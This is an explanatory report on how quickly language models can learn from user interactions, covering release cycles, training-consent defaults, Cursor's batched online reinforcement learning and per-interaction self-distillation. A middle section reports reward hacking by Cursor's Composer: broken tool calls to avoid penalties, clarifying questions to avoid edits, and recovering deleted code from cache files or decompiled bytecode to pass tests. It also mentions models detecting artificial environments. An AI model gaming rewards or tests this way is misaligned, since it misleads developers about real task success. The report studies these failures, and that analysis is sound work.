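# How quickly language models can learn from their users: fast weight updates, their costs and their security risks

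## How user data reaches a language model today, and how long it takes

A large language model is a program that writes text one *token* (a word or word fragment) at a time. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all work this way, and ordinary use does not change their weights. Users' corrections can reach the weights only if the developer trains and releases a new version. Researchers disagree about how much faster that could happen, and about whether it should.

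Training has two main phases. In the first, *pretraining*, the model predicts each next token in a very large amount of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early predictions are close to random. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that actually came next, its error is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The training program calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, moves the weight slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next stretch of text. The result is a pretrained base model, which continues text well but follows instructions poorly.

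*Post-training* turns that base into an assistant. Some of it trains the model to imitate example conversations with good answers. Much of the rest is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a *reward signal* (a number that training tries to raise), and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The number may come from a person's rating or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. It only approximates what the designers want, and a model can end up raising it in ways they did not intend (*reward hacking*), for instance by writing code that passes the tests and does nothing else. During post-training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, which it can test, deploy or restore later.

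### A correction that does not last

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to load a data file. A library in the project renamed one of its functions last month, and the assistant writes the old name. The programmer types the new name, and the assistant corrects the line and uses the new name for the rest of the afternoon. The next morning, the programmer opens a new session and the assistant writes the old name again.

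The correction influenced every answer that afternoon because it was in the *context*, the text a model receives when it answers, which includes the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any attached files. The new session's context lacked the correction, and the weights favoured the old name as strongly as before. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical assistant, CodeBot, that similarly repeats an error on a user's code after a hundred corrections. CodeBot is a *fixed model*, a deployed model whose weights do not change until the developer releases a new version. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that praise does not change such a model either.

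An assistant may well get the function name right the next morning, usually because of *external memory*, meaning notes, documents or instructions that the product stores outside the weights and places in the context when needed. Transformer explains that Claude's apparent memory of a user is chat information in a separate database. Deleting the note shows whether the correction was stored there or in the weights. If it was only in the note, the assistant goes back to the old name. A weight change would survive the deletion, and if the developer made it in the shared model, it would also reach other users of the same library, who get nothing from one programmer's notes.

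### Permission to train on the conversation

The developer needs permission to train on the correction before it can reach the weights. On personal plans, the defaults mostly favour training. OpenAI turns data sharing on for ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and opting out covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Anthropic asks people on its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose, including for coding sessions in Claude Code, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Before that change, Anthropic trained on such conversations only if users had switched the setting on. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, a record kept for the Open Terms Archive, classes the new arrangement as opt-out. Google ties training to a setting called Keep Activity, according to its *Gemini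 Apps Privacy Notice*. GitHub, whose Copilot is a coding assistant like the one in the example, announced in March 2026 that it would start training on the interactions of Free, Pro and Pro+ users on April 24 unless they opted out, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026).

Business customers have different terms. OpenAI does not train by default on ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu, or on traffic through its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model). Anthropic's consumer arrangement does not cover its commercial services or API, and GitHub excludes Copilot Business and Enterprise. If the programmer in the example works on an employer's account, the correction will probably never reach the weights. Any estimate of the delay therefore leaves out these users, who presumably include many of the people who use the models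 for the most demanding work.

Users who opt out of training may overlook the exception for feedback. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if they rate a response thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the entire conversation can be used for training. When a Gemini user with Keep Activity off submits feedback, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of that user's chats. Anthropic makes an exception for submitted feedback too, and its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* adds another for conversations flagged for safety review, which may be used to train the models its safeguards team uses.

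Retention rules limit how old a conversation can be when a company trains on it, though the company could train on it much sooner, even within a week. Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training pipelines for up to five years if the user allows training, and otherwise applies a 30-day retention period. Google deletes activity after 18 months by default, keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years, and holds chats for 72 hours when Keep Activity is off.

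### From a transcript to a training example

The next step is filtering. Anthropic separates chats from the user's identity and then filters or obscures sensitive data. Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside reviewers. Developers also have reason to look for *data poisoning*, the planting of material in training data to change what a model learns. None of the three companies states how long this takes. Filtering can also remove the detail that made the example useful. If the renamed function belongs to a private library, a privacy filter may remove its name.

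What survives is a transcript, and a transcript is not yet a lesson. The developer could turn the programmer's correction into training material in several ways:

- It could pair the original request with the corrected code, as a demonstration to imitate. Google has reviewers suggest better responses to some chats and uses their suggestions to improve its models.
- It could mark the first answer as worse than the second and derive a reward signal from the comparison. GitHub collects the raw material for this: which outputs users accepted or modified, and how they rated them.
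- It could write an automatic test for the renamed function and let the model practise against it.
- It could use the programmer's message directly. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* proposes training a model toward the answers it gives once it has seen the user's follow-up, and observes that such follow-ups typically go to waste.

The large developers do not publish which of these they use, or in what proportions. Some evidence suggests that using interaction data helps. GitHub reports that adding such data from Microsoft employees increased how often users accepted suggestions in several programming languages. It gives no figures and describes no comparison group, so the claim shows little more than that the company is satisfied with the result.

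Even if one correction reaches this stage, it is far from certain to fix the error. Each example changes the weights only slightly. If a function name appears thousands of times in old code on the web, a single transcript will not stop the model from using it, unless other users make the same correction or the developer generates more examples from the transcript.

### Waiting, training, testing, release

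The example now waits for a training run. A developer could technically train on it tonight, but one reason not to is *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier skills or knowledge when a model trains on new data. An article in Transformer describes two ways to update a model without retraining it on everything. Developers can mix old data with the new, or they can train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights on top of an unchanged model. The usual kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Google lets business customers use to adapt Gemini. The article's conclusion that developers must retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material is therefore too strong. Developers can also repeat post-training without repeating pretraining, because post-training starts from an existing checkpoint.

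Because of this delay, user data is usually not *on-policy*, which matters for reinforcement learning. On-policy data are interactions produced by the same version of the model that is being trained on them. By the time the programmer's correction reaches a training run, it usually concerns a mistake made by an older version. The new version may not make that mistake, and users have not yet encountered the mistakes it does make.

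After training, the new checkpoint has to pass an *evaluation gate*, the tests required before deployment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and stresses that freezing the model lets testers examine the same version that users will later get. There is little public evidence on how long this stage lasts. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel writes in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public four months later, in June. He cites no source for the dates, and Anthropic has given the name Mythos to more than one model, so the four-month figure is a rough guide to how long a developer may hold back a strong model. Rollout is short by comparison. According to *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* (2026), from the catalogue LLM Reference, OpenAI introduced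 GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations on September 3, 2026, with ChatGPT subscribers and API customers to follow within days.

The whole sequence of collecting data, training, testing and deploying is the *release cycle*.

### Is the delay one to two years?

No developer publishes how long it takes for a user's message to lead to a changed model, but developers do give a *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which a model's training data ends. The gap between the cutoff and the model's release covers the later stages of the process, including any remaining training, testing and rollout.

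Each gap in the table below runs from the end of the cutoff month, or from the exact cutoff date where the developer gives one. Two editions of Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* give the cutoffs for the four older Claude models, which Anthropic announced between September 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1* give both the cutoff and launch dates for those models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives the cutoff for Claude Opus 5.5. Reuters reported that model's launch in September 2026 in "Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5".

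| Model | Training data ends | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | September 2025 | 2 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | October 2025 | 2 to 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | November 2025 | just under 3 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | February 2026 | 5 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | just over 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4 months |
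| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 22, 2026 | just under 3 months |

The wait before the training cutoff adds to these gaps. Anthropic's cutoffs move in jumps. The cutoff is August 2025 for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, January 2026 for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, May 2026 for Opus 5, and June 2026 for the models after it. A conversation on September 1, 2025 just missed the August cutoff. The next cutoff was in January, and Fable 5 came out on June 9, so the conversation could have taken up to about nine months to reach users. A conversation in the last days of June 2026 could have been in Fable 5.1 two months later. The published dates therefore allow a delay of two to nine months for Anthropic's large models, assuming that the company used the conversation at the first opportunity, which nobody outside it can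 check.

The jumps also suggest a quicker route. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5 without moving the cutoff, and it did the same with Fable 5.2, which it lists with the same June 2026 date as its predecessor. Such releases are probably new rounds of post-training on an existing base model, although a new base trained on data of the same age would look no different from outside. Read literally, "trained on data up until August 2025" means that a user's correction from October 2025 could not have entered Opus 4.6 this way. But developers publish cutoffs mainly to tell customers which events a model's training covers, and they do not state whether ratings and reinforcement-learning tasks count toward them. If later user data does enter in post-training, the spacing of releases implies a delay of roughly two to four months, though no developer has confirmed this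 estimate.

An estimate of one to two years is therefore too long for the leading models of 2026, but it has some basis. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ten months after its training cutoff of September 30, 2024, not counting any time the data waited for the training run to start. Small models are also replaced less often. In September 2026, Anthropic's fastest model was still Haiku 4.5, whose training data ended in July 2025 and whose "reliable knowledge cutoff" (the date up to which its knowledge is dependable) was February 2025. Someone who corrected it on its release in October 2025 had to wait about a year for Haiku 5.5, the first Haiku model that could have learned from the correction. Customers who build software on one version also often stay with it. Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5 available until at least June 9, 2027, when its newest training data will be more than 16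 months old.

### Three speeds and three views

User data can change a model's weights at three speeds. The slowest is the release cycle, which takes a few months to more than a year. In *batched online learning*, the developer repeatedly collects a batch of live interactions, trains on it, tests the result and deploys it, all within hours or days. The programmer's correction would join thousands of others in tonight's batch and might take effect tomorrow or later in the week. *Per-interaction learning* changes the weights within seconds or minutes, after one exchange or a few, so the correction would outlast the programmer's session. Storing a note can be just as fast, but it doesn't change the weights.

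There are three views on how developers should let models learn from users. One is to update the weights in frequent batches. The code-editor company Cursor does this with its autocomplete model, which learns from the edits users accept across more than 400 million requests a day, according to Patel in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Another is to learn from each interaction. Its supporters argue that jobs and organizations differ too much for the same lessons to suit them all. The third is to keep the weights fixed and store what is learned outside them. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The choice depends partly on whether users' reactions are a sound training signal or only show what pleased them, and on whether fast updates are worth the extra computing and the skills the model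 forgets. It also depends on security, since a model that learns from its users can learn from hostile ones. Many evaluation and alignment methods also assume a single static model, as Chan notes in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, so it is unclear whether anyone can properly test, study or repair a model that keeps changing.

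## The case for updating the weights in batches every few hours or days

If the programmer in the example had used a model updated every five hours, the rejected function name could have been used in training that same evening. Cursor has described similarly fast update cycles for its autocomplete model and its coding agent.

In his June 2026 essay, Patel argues that the large developers throw away their most valuable data. He describes them as betting that a model will become a general problem-solver by practising on millions of automatically checkable tasks. Patel thinks an automatic check is not enough, because a model learns so little from each attempt that it must also be able to repeat the task thousands of times from an identical start, a property he calls "grindability". A developer can arrange this for a missing software feature by copying the project a thousand times and setting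 a copy of the model to work on each. Real shopping sites block bots, so a model cannot practise purchases on them in this way, though engineers can build imitation sites with a lot of labour. They cannot build an imitation election, lawsuit or new company, where the outcome takes months or years and nobody can rerun the attempt to see which decision mattered.

According to this argument, a model can learn such work only from deployment, which shows how organizations operate, what they use the model for and where it goes wrong. Patel compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to do an internship. He also says that 30 to 50% of a developer's computing goes to answering users, though he gives no source for the figure, and that none of this computing improves the model.

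The saving in computing is smaller than that figure suggests. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Cursor's Composer 2 model, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computing as generating it, if both run efficiently. A developer that trains on users' sessions therefore saves only the computing needed to generate the text, roughly a quarter of the total. The information in the sessions is a stronger reason to use them.

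Cursor's engineers make a narrower argument about coding, where artificial practice works unusually well. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues observed in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers can simulate the computer on which a coding model runs its commands much more easily than they can simulate the person directing it. Developers can train a second model to play the user, but the first model then learns to satisfy the second model's errors too. The simulated computer is also imperfect, and Cassano says that the model can sometimes detect an artificial environment and then tries tricks that earn reward there. With live sessions, the model trains on the same users and projects that it will serve afterwards.

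Batched updates are older than these products. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described updating their models roughly once a week. Crowdworkers talked to the current assistant and chose the better of two replies. The researchers added these choices to their earlier data and trained a *preference model*, which predicts which reply people would choose. They used its scores as the reward for training the next assistant, which the crowdworkers then talked to in turn. Bai and colleagues found that the weekly rounds improved both the data and the assistant. However, Anthropic paid its crowdworkers to compare replies, while Cursor's users reveal the model's quality only as a by-product of doing their own work.

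### Cursor Tab and the price of a bad suggestion

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trains the model on which predictions programmers accept or ignore, with 1.5 to 2 hours between training steps. If Tab's 400 million daily requests arrived evenly, 25 to 33 million would come in between steps.

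Cursor wanted to avoid distracting programmers with bad suggestions. Sometimes the code doesn't reveal what the programmer will do next, and then even a perfect model should show nothing. One solution is a separate filter. Jain cites a 2022 analysis which found that GitHub Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and skipped any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor preferred to change the suggestion model itself so that it would stop producing bad suggestions.

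Jain illustrates the method with a simple reward rule. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15. Showing nothing gives a reward of 0, so a suggestion is worthwhile only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. To set a different threshold *t*, a developer would give a reward of 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, because it also depends on the suggestion's size and on the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more, but the principle is the same. Training pushes the model toward showing only suggestions with a positive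 expected reward, so nobody has to program a threshold into it.

Training does this with a *policy gradient*, a method of reinforcement learning. The "policy" is the model, seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. In symbols,

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the state of the user's code, a for the action (a particular suggestion, or silence) and π for the probability the model gives to that action. R is the reward, and J is the average reward that training is meant to raise. Moving the weights in the direction ∇ log π makes the action more probable. Multiplying by R gives a step in that direction when the user accepts a suggestion and a smaller step in the opposite direction when the user rejects one. Silence has a reward of 0, so it produces no step, but it still becomes more common where users reject suggestions because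 the probabilities have to add up to one.

### Why the data has to be fresh

The E in the formula is an average over the current model's actions, which is why on-policy data matters so much to Cursor. Suppose that on a certain kind of line, version 1 shows suggestion A nine times in ten and suggestion B once, and users prefer B. After an update, version 2 shows them equally often. If Cursor computed a second update from version 1's records, the average would still count A nine times as heavily as B, and the information about B would come from the few times users saw it. Engineers can reweight old records to correct the proportions, but the records contain no reactions to suggestions that version 1 never showed.

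Cursor therefore has to release each new checkpoint to users before it can calculate the next step properly, which makes deployment a stage of training. A developer that waits three months between updates can still learn from user data, but it gets far fewer steps based on the reactions of people who used the latest version.

Jain reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. He does not give the rate itself, but if both percentages are relative and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79 and accept about 30, while the number they rejected would fall from 70 to about 49. On this reading, Tab improved mainly by withholding suggestions that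 users would have rejected. The reward rule encourages this, and it helps anyone whose concentration a bad suggestion breaks, but it is weaker evidence that user reactions can teach a model to write better code.

*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an imitation of Cursor Tab's method by the team behind RLinf, an open-source training framework. The team lacked enough real users, so it had another language model score the completions of a model with 1.5 billion weights from 0 to 10. After training on about 3,000 Python samples, the model's average score on 1,000 test samples rose from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above that of a model from the same family with 32 billion weights. The experiment shows that a model can improve when each request yields only one response and one rating. It did not test whether programmers' acceptances are as informative as an AI judge's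 scores, and only Cursor has reported results on that question.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is a larger model than Tab and does longer jobs. It reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Jackson and colleagues call its version of batched online learning "real-time RL", and one round goes as follows:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint and turns their behaviour into usable signals.
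2. Cursor's data systems gather billions of tokens from these interactions and convert the users' responses into rewards. Cassano speaks of signals that a user was "happy or sad" about the model's output, but Cursor keeps the exact formula secret.
3. The training program calculates an adjustment for all of the model's weights, not for a small adapter, and applies it.
4. The new checkpoint goes through an evaluation gate, which includes the company's own CursorBench, to catch significant regressions.
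5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint, and the next round begins with the responses to it.

Each round takes about five hours, so four fit in a day. The gate also has to run in those hours, which limits what it can test.

Each round needs billions of tokens because a single reaction provides very little information. In artificial training, the model can attempt one task 16 or 128 times, and the program can compare each attempt with the group's average. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that supplied part of Composer's training infrastructure, points out in the same interview that a live user provides only one attempt. That attempt may succeed because the model made a good decision, the task was easy or the user was undemanding. Only an average over many users can separate these explanations.

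Training needs many examples to detect small differences in what users prefer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users keep 30% of the edits a model makes in one style and 31% of those it makes in another. With 1,000 examples of each, chance alone typically shifts the measured difference by about two percentage points, twice the real difference. With 100,000 of each, the chance error falls to about 0.2 points, which is small enough to identify the better style. Training has to estimate many such differences at once. Jackson and colleagues report that the signal is noisy even with on-policy data and that progress requires large batches. They write that stale data would add to the difficulty and make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

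Cursor tolerates some stale data in artificial training. The machines that generate attempts and those that update the weights work simultaneously, so some attempts come from a version of the model that is a few steps old. Dzhulgakov puts the loss at perhaps a few percent, and the company more than recovers it by keeping its processors busy. With live users, Cassano says, Cursor lets processors sit idle to keep the data fresh, a process Cassano calls "pretty inefficient" for now.

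This method also doesn't teach the model the new function name from the programmer's correction, even though the programmer typed it. When the programmer replaces the old name, Cursor can register that the edit did not last and give it a low reward, which makes the old name less probable. To learn the new name, the model has to produce it by itself at some point and earn a better reward. Across millions of sessions this will happen for a popular library, but it may never happen for a private one.

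### What the A/B test measured

Cursor tested the results on users of Auto, the setting in which it chooses the model for them. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions to different groups of users over the same period, which is better evidence than a comparison of this month with last month. For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits by the model that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
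| Dissatisfied follow-up messages from users | −3.13% |
| Latency (the delay before users get a result) | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, and the first is close to what a programmer wants from a coding model. But the figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. Suppose users sent a dissatisfied message after 10% of responses before the change. If −3.13% is a relative change, which seems likely, the rate fell to 9.7%, or about three fewer dissatisfied messages per thousand responses. If it is a change in percentage points, the rate fell to 6.9%, an improvement ten times as large. Jackson and colleagues also do not report the number of users, the length of the test or the confidence intervals, which would show how much of the result could be due to chance. They do not explain the drop in latency either. Composer may have learned to take fewer steps, which would help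 users only if those steps were unnecessary.

The measures may also overlap with the reward. If Cursor rewards edits that users keep, then a rise in kept edits shows that the training worked as intended, but not that the code was better, since people also keep code with faults they have not noticed. Independent programmers could check this by judging code from both versions without knowing which was which. Cursor has reported no such comparison, and outsiders cannot make one without access to the two checkpoints. The results therefore support only the claim that a company with a very large user base can run the cycle several times a day and get small improvements on its own measures.

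### Two ways Composer cheated

Jackson and colleagues are unusually open about reward hacking and describe two cases of it. They expect more of it in live training than in artificial training, because the model can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects data, converts it into signals or calculates the reward.

The first involved *tool calls*, the pieces of output with which Composer reads a file or runs a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call. On a task where Composer was likely to fail, a proper attempt usually brought a negative reward, while a broken call brought none. Composer began to produce broken calls on such tasks. The engineers described this as deliberate, but the policy gradient can produce this behavior without any plan on the model's part. Each failure made proper attempts less probable and everything else more probable, including broken calls,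 which were never penalized. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

The second was harder to see because the behaviour is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it never wrote, so it started to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, just as it wants Tab to stay silent when acceptance is unlikely. But Tab's rule also encourages suggestions by giving 0.75 for each accepted one, whereas Composer's reward kept favouring fewer edits because of a quirk that the engineers do not specify. The share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize it.

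Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in an artificial environment gets a higher score, but real users who want their work done will not put up with it, so each hack reveals a flaw in the training system. Cursor's later experience supports the point about artificial environments. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes tasks in which Cursor removed a feature from a codebase and rewarded the model for rebuilding it so that the tests passed. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. No user was waiting for the result, and Cursor needed monitoring tools to find the shortcuts.

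The second half has less support. Engineers, rather than complaining users, caught the excess of clarifying questions. The broken tool calls must have annoyed people, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance never affected the reward. Users can expose cheating only if it bothers them and the developer measures their reaction. Flattery, for example, may please the people it misleads. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads by definition to a better model. That is true, but in both of their cases the reward failed to capture what users wanted.

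### What the method needs before it can start

Batched online learning cannot build a good model from a poor one, because people stop using a bad assistant and leave it no reactions to learn from. Failed experiments also do more harm with real users, since a strange answer can disrupt a customer's work as well as waste computing. Cursor therefore teaches Composer to reason and use tools in artificial environments first. In the interview, Dzhulgakov calls the live stage the "cherry on top", and Cassano hopes it will one day be a big cherry. Deployment may reveal things that no artificial environment contains, as Patel argues, but people won't give a model the work that reveals them until it is competent. Patel accepts this, and credits training on checkable tasks with making models competent enough to start.

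Fast cycles also depend on short tasks. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer's users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit, so a five-hour round can include both the edit and the reaction. They expect future agents to work in the background and get feedback only every few hours or less often, though that feedback would be clearer because it would concern a finished job. Cassano says that Cursor was shortening its cycle while it worked out the settings and would have to lengthen it again as tasks grew. If tasks took a week, a model could not learn from their outcomes every five hours, and batched updates would lose much of their speed advantage over a release cycle of two or three months, although they could still be several times faster.

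Patel's third condition, which counts against his own hopes for the method, is that the model learns the same thing from many users. The online learning that companies have shipped so far does this across millions of users, as Tab does with accepted edits. Patel knows of no model that learns different things for different users this way, because one person's sessions contain too little data. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations or types of work, but this is difficult because updates need large batches. A company whose programmers produced 1,000 usable reactions a day would need 100 days to collect 100,000.

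### Does anyone update this way now?

Elon Musk promised weekly updates, with release notes, for a much more widely used kind of product, the general chatbot Grok from his company xAI. He made the promise when he announced a public beta on February 17, 2026, according to BASENOR's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026). BASENOR sells Tesla accessories and is a weak source for anything beyond the announcement. Its *Grok 4.20 Is Live* dates the second beta to March 3, two weeks after the first, and quotes Musk's later claim that major upgrades were "still landing every week". LatestLY reported that the second beta followed instructions better, made fewer false claims about its own abilities and displayed scientific notation more reliably.

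xAI's own record does not show a weekly rhythm. xAI's *Release Notes* (2026) list Grok 4.20 on March 10, Grok 4.5 on July 8, Grok 4.6 on August 12 and Grok 4.7 on September 21. The last three are five to six weeks apart. That is fast by the standards of the industry but nowhere near weekly. The notes do not disprove Musk's claim, because they cover the API and the beta was in the consumer product. They are also incomplete. They omit Grok 4.3, which Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* lists with a release date of May 27. xAI could have changed the chatbot between these dates without an entry.

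The notes don't include an explanation of how Grok would learn from a week of use. BASENOR writes of a "Rapid Learning Architecture", but in its first article it only infers from Musk's promise that xAI must be using continuous learning or rapid fine-tuning. A company can improve a chatbot every week without either. It can release a new round of ordinary post-training or rewrite the chatbot's standing instructions, without using anyone's reactions to change the weights. Until xAI explains what changed and how, its claim adds nothing to the evidence from Cursor.

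The two companies now have the same owner. On August 14, 2026, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX, which had merged with xAI earlier in the year, had completed its purchase of Cursor. SpaceX paid $60 billion, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. It is unclear whether Cursor still runs the five-hour cycle. Its announcement is about access to more processors, cheaper models and Grok 4.6, which Cursor helped to build. Its earlier account of Composer 2.5 describes artificial tasks and written hints at the point of an error. It does not mention real-time RL, perhaps only because the method was no longer news.

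A 2026 conference talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson suggests that user feedback still matters to the company's training. According to a summary by AI Engineer (2026), the conference's organizer, Cursor collects feedback on each release, tests whether users prefer one checkpoint to another, and uses the answers to write better evaluations and harder training problems. This could equally describe the same fast cycle or a slower one, in which users' reactions help engineers decide what to train on next but never serve as the reward. Cassano's interview, from a couple of weeks after the launch of Composer 2, is clearer evidence that the fast cycle was running. He said Cursor was shipping a new version every few hours, but that was before the purchase.

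## The case for learning from each interaction within seconds

Cursor's five-hour cycle cannot teach Composer the new name of a function in a private library, even after a programmer has typed it. Supporters of per-interaction learning want a model to learn the name after one mention, as a new colleague would. They object that a model trained in batches repeats an error to everyone who runs into it until the next round finishes. They also object that a batch pools many users, so the model learns what they have in common and loses what is particular to one person or workplace.

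In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) share Patel's view that models can learn lessons in deployment that no developer can prepare in advance.

The comparison with a colleague is loose, because someone who hears a new function name may write it down, and an assistant with external memory can already do that in seconds. Advocates of per-interaction learning therefore have to show that changing a model's weights achieves something that saving a note doesn't, and that the model can make the change from very few examples without damaging the rest of what it knows.

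### Recommenders already learn within minutes

Some large commercial models do update this fast. A *recommender system* chooses which video, post or advertisement to show by predicting how likely the user is to click on it. Most of its weights are in *embedding tables*, which hold a row of numbers for each user, video or other item. A much smaller neural network, the *dense* part, combines the relevant rows into a prediction. *QuickUpdate* (Matam, Ramezani and colleagues, 2024) reports that at Meta, the tables account for more than 99% of a model that takes up terabytes.

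ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built a recommender system called Monolith that trains on clicks as they arrive. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, describe what happens to each one:

1. The system writes the user's action to one queue and the data behind the recommendation to another.
2. A program matches the two and turns them into a training example. Someone may buy an item days after seeing it, so the program keeps older unmatched data on disk.
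3. A training machine reads the example and adjusts the weights on the training servers.
4. Every few minutes, the system copies the table rows that have changed to the servers that answer users, which keep running in the meantime. It copies the dense part less often.

Other systems are faster or more selective. Matam and colleagues report that Kraken sends out table rows whenever their values change and the dense part of the model every few seconds. Ekko speeds up delivery to many servers by exploiting the fact that updates change few rows and tend to change the same ones repeatedly. But sending every changed row of a very large model requires transferring a lot of data. For example, 58% of Meta's model changes within ten minutes.

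Meta's QuickUpdate therefore sends the full model only every six hours. Every ten minutes, it sends the 5% of rows with the strongest recent training signal. In replays of recorded production data, its prediction error stayed on average within 0.01% of a fully updated model's, the largest gap Meta tolerates. QuickUpdate used less than a thirteenth of the bandwidth needed to send the full model every ten minutes. A model seven hours out of date did more than 0.6% worse than a fully updated one, about sixty times the tolerance.

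But even these systems learn little from a single event. Monolith gives a new user or video a row only after it has appeared a minimum number of times. Liu and colleagues explain that rows with only a handful of examples are too poorly trained to improve predictions.

### Why a language model is harder to update

A click mostly changes a few rows, such as the user's and the video's. If one user takes up fishing, the change to that user's row doesn't affect any other user's row. A language model has a table of rows for tokens but no row for the programmer, and the weights that make it prefer the old function name also help to produce other people's answers. A developer could train a separate adapter for each user, which has its own drawbacks, or change the shared weights and risk leaking one user's private information into another's conversation.

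A recommender also gets more direct feedback than a language model. It predicts whether the user will click on an item, and the user's response soon shows whether the prediction was right. When the programmer types "they renamed that", the message is evidence about the previous answer, but the training program still has to determine which part was wrong and what should replace it. Many messages contain no such evidence because the user has moved on to another task.

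Liu and colleagues also saw less need for fast updates in language models. They write that "visual and linguistic patterns barely develop in a time scale of centuries", whereas a user's interests can shift within a minute. Their claim about language is roughly true of grammar, but people also ask language models about news, prices and software libraries, which can change overnight.

Recommenders show that a company can continuously retrain and redistribute a huge model while people use it, but they can't learn from words. A language model can, which gives it an advantage because a sentence can carry far more information than a click.

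### Turning a reply into a training signal

The reply "use the new name, `load_table`" identifies the error and supplies the correction, and a language model can already act on it while it is in the context. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, by researchers at ETH Zurich and MIT, turns this ability into a training method. *Distillation* means training one model to imitate another. In *self-distillation*, the model imitates itself as it behaves with extra information, in this case the user's reply. One update works as follows:

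1. The model receives the conversation, x, and writes an answer, y.
2. The user responds with a message, o.
3. The training program adds o to the original prompt, with a note that it is a future message from the user. The same model then calculates how probable each token of its old answer is in light of the reply. It does not write a new answer, which saves computing.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the model's probabilities without the reply move toward its probabilities with the reply.

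For the token in position *i*, the signal is

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

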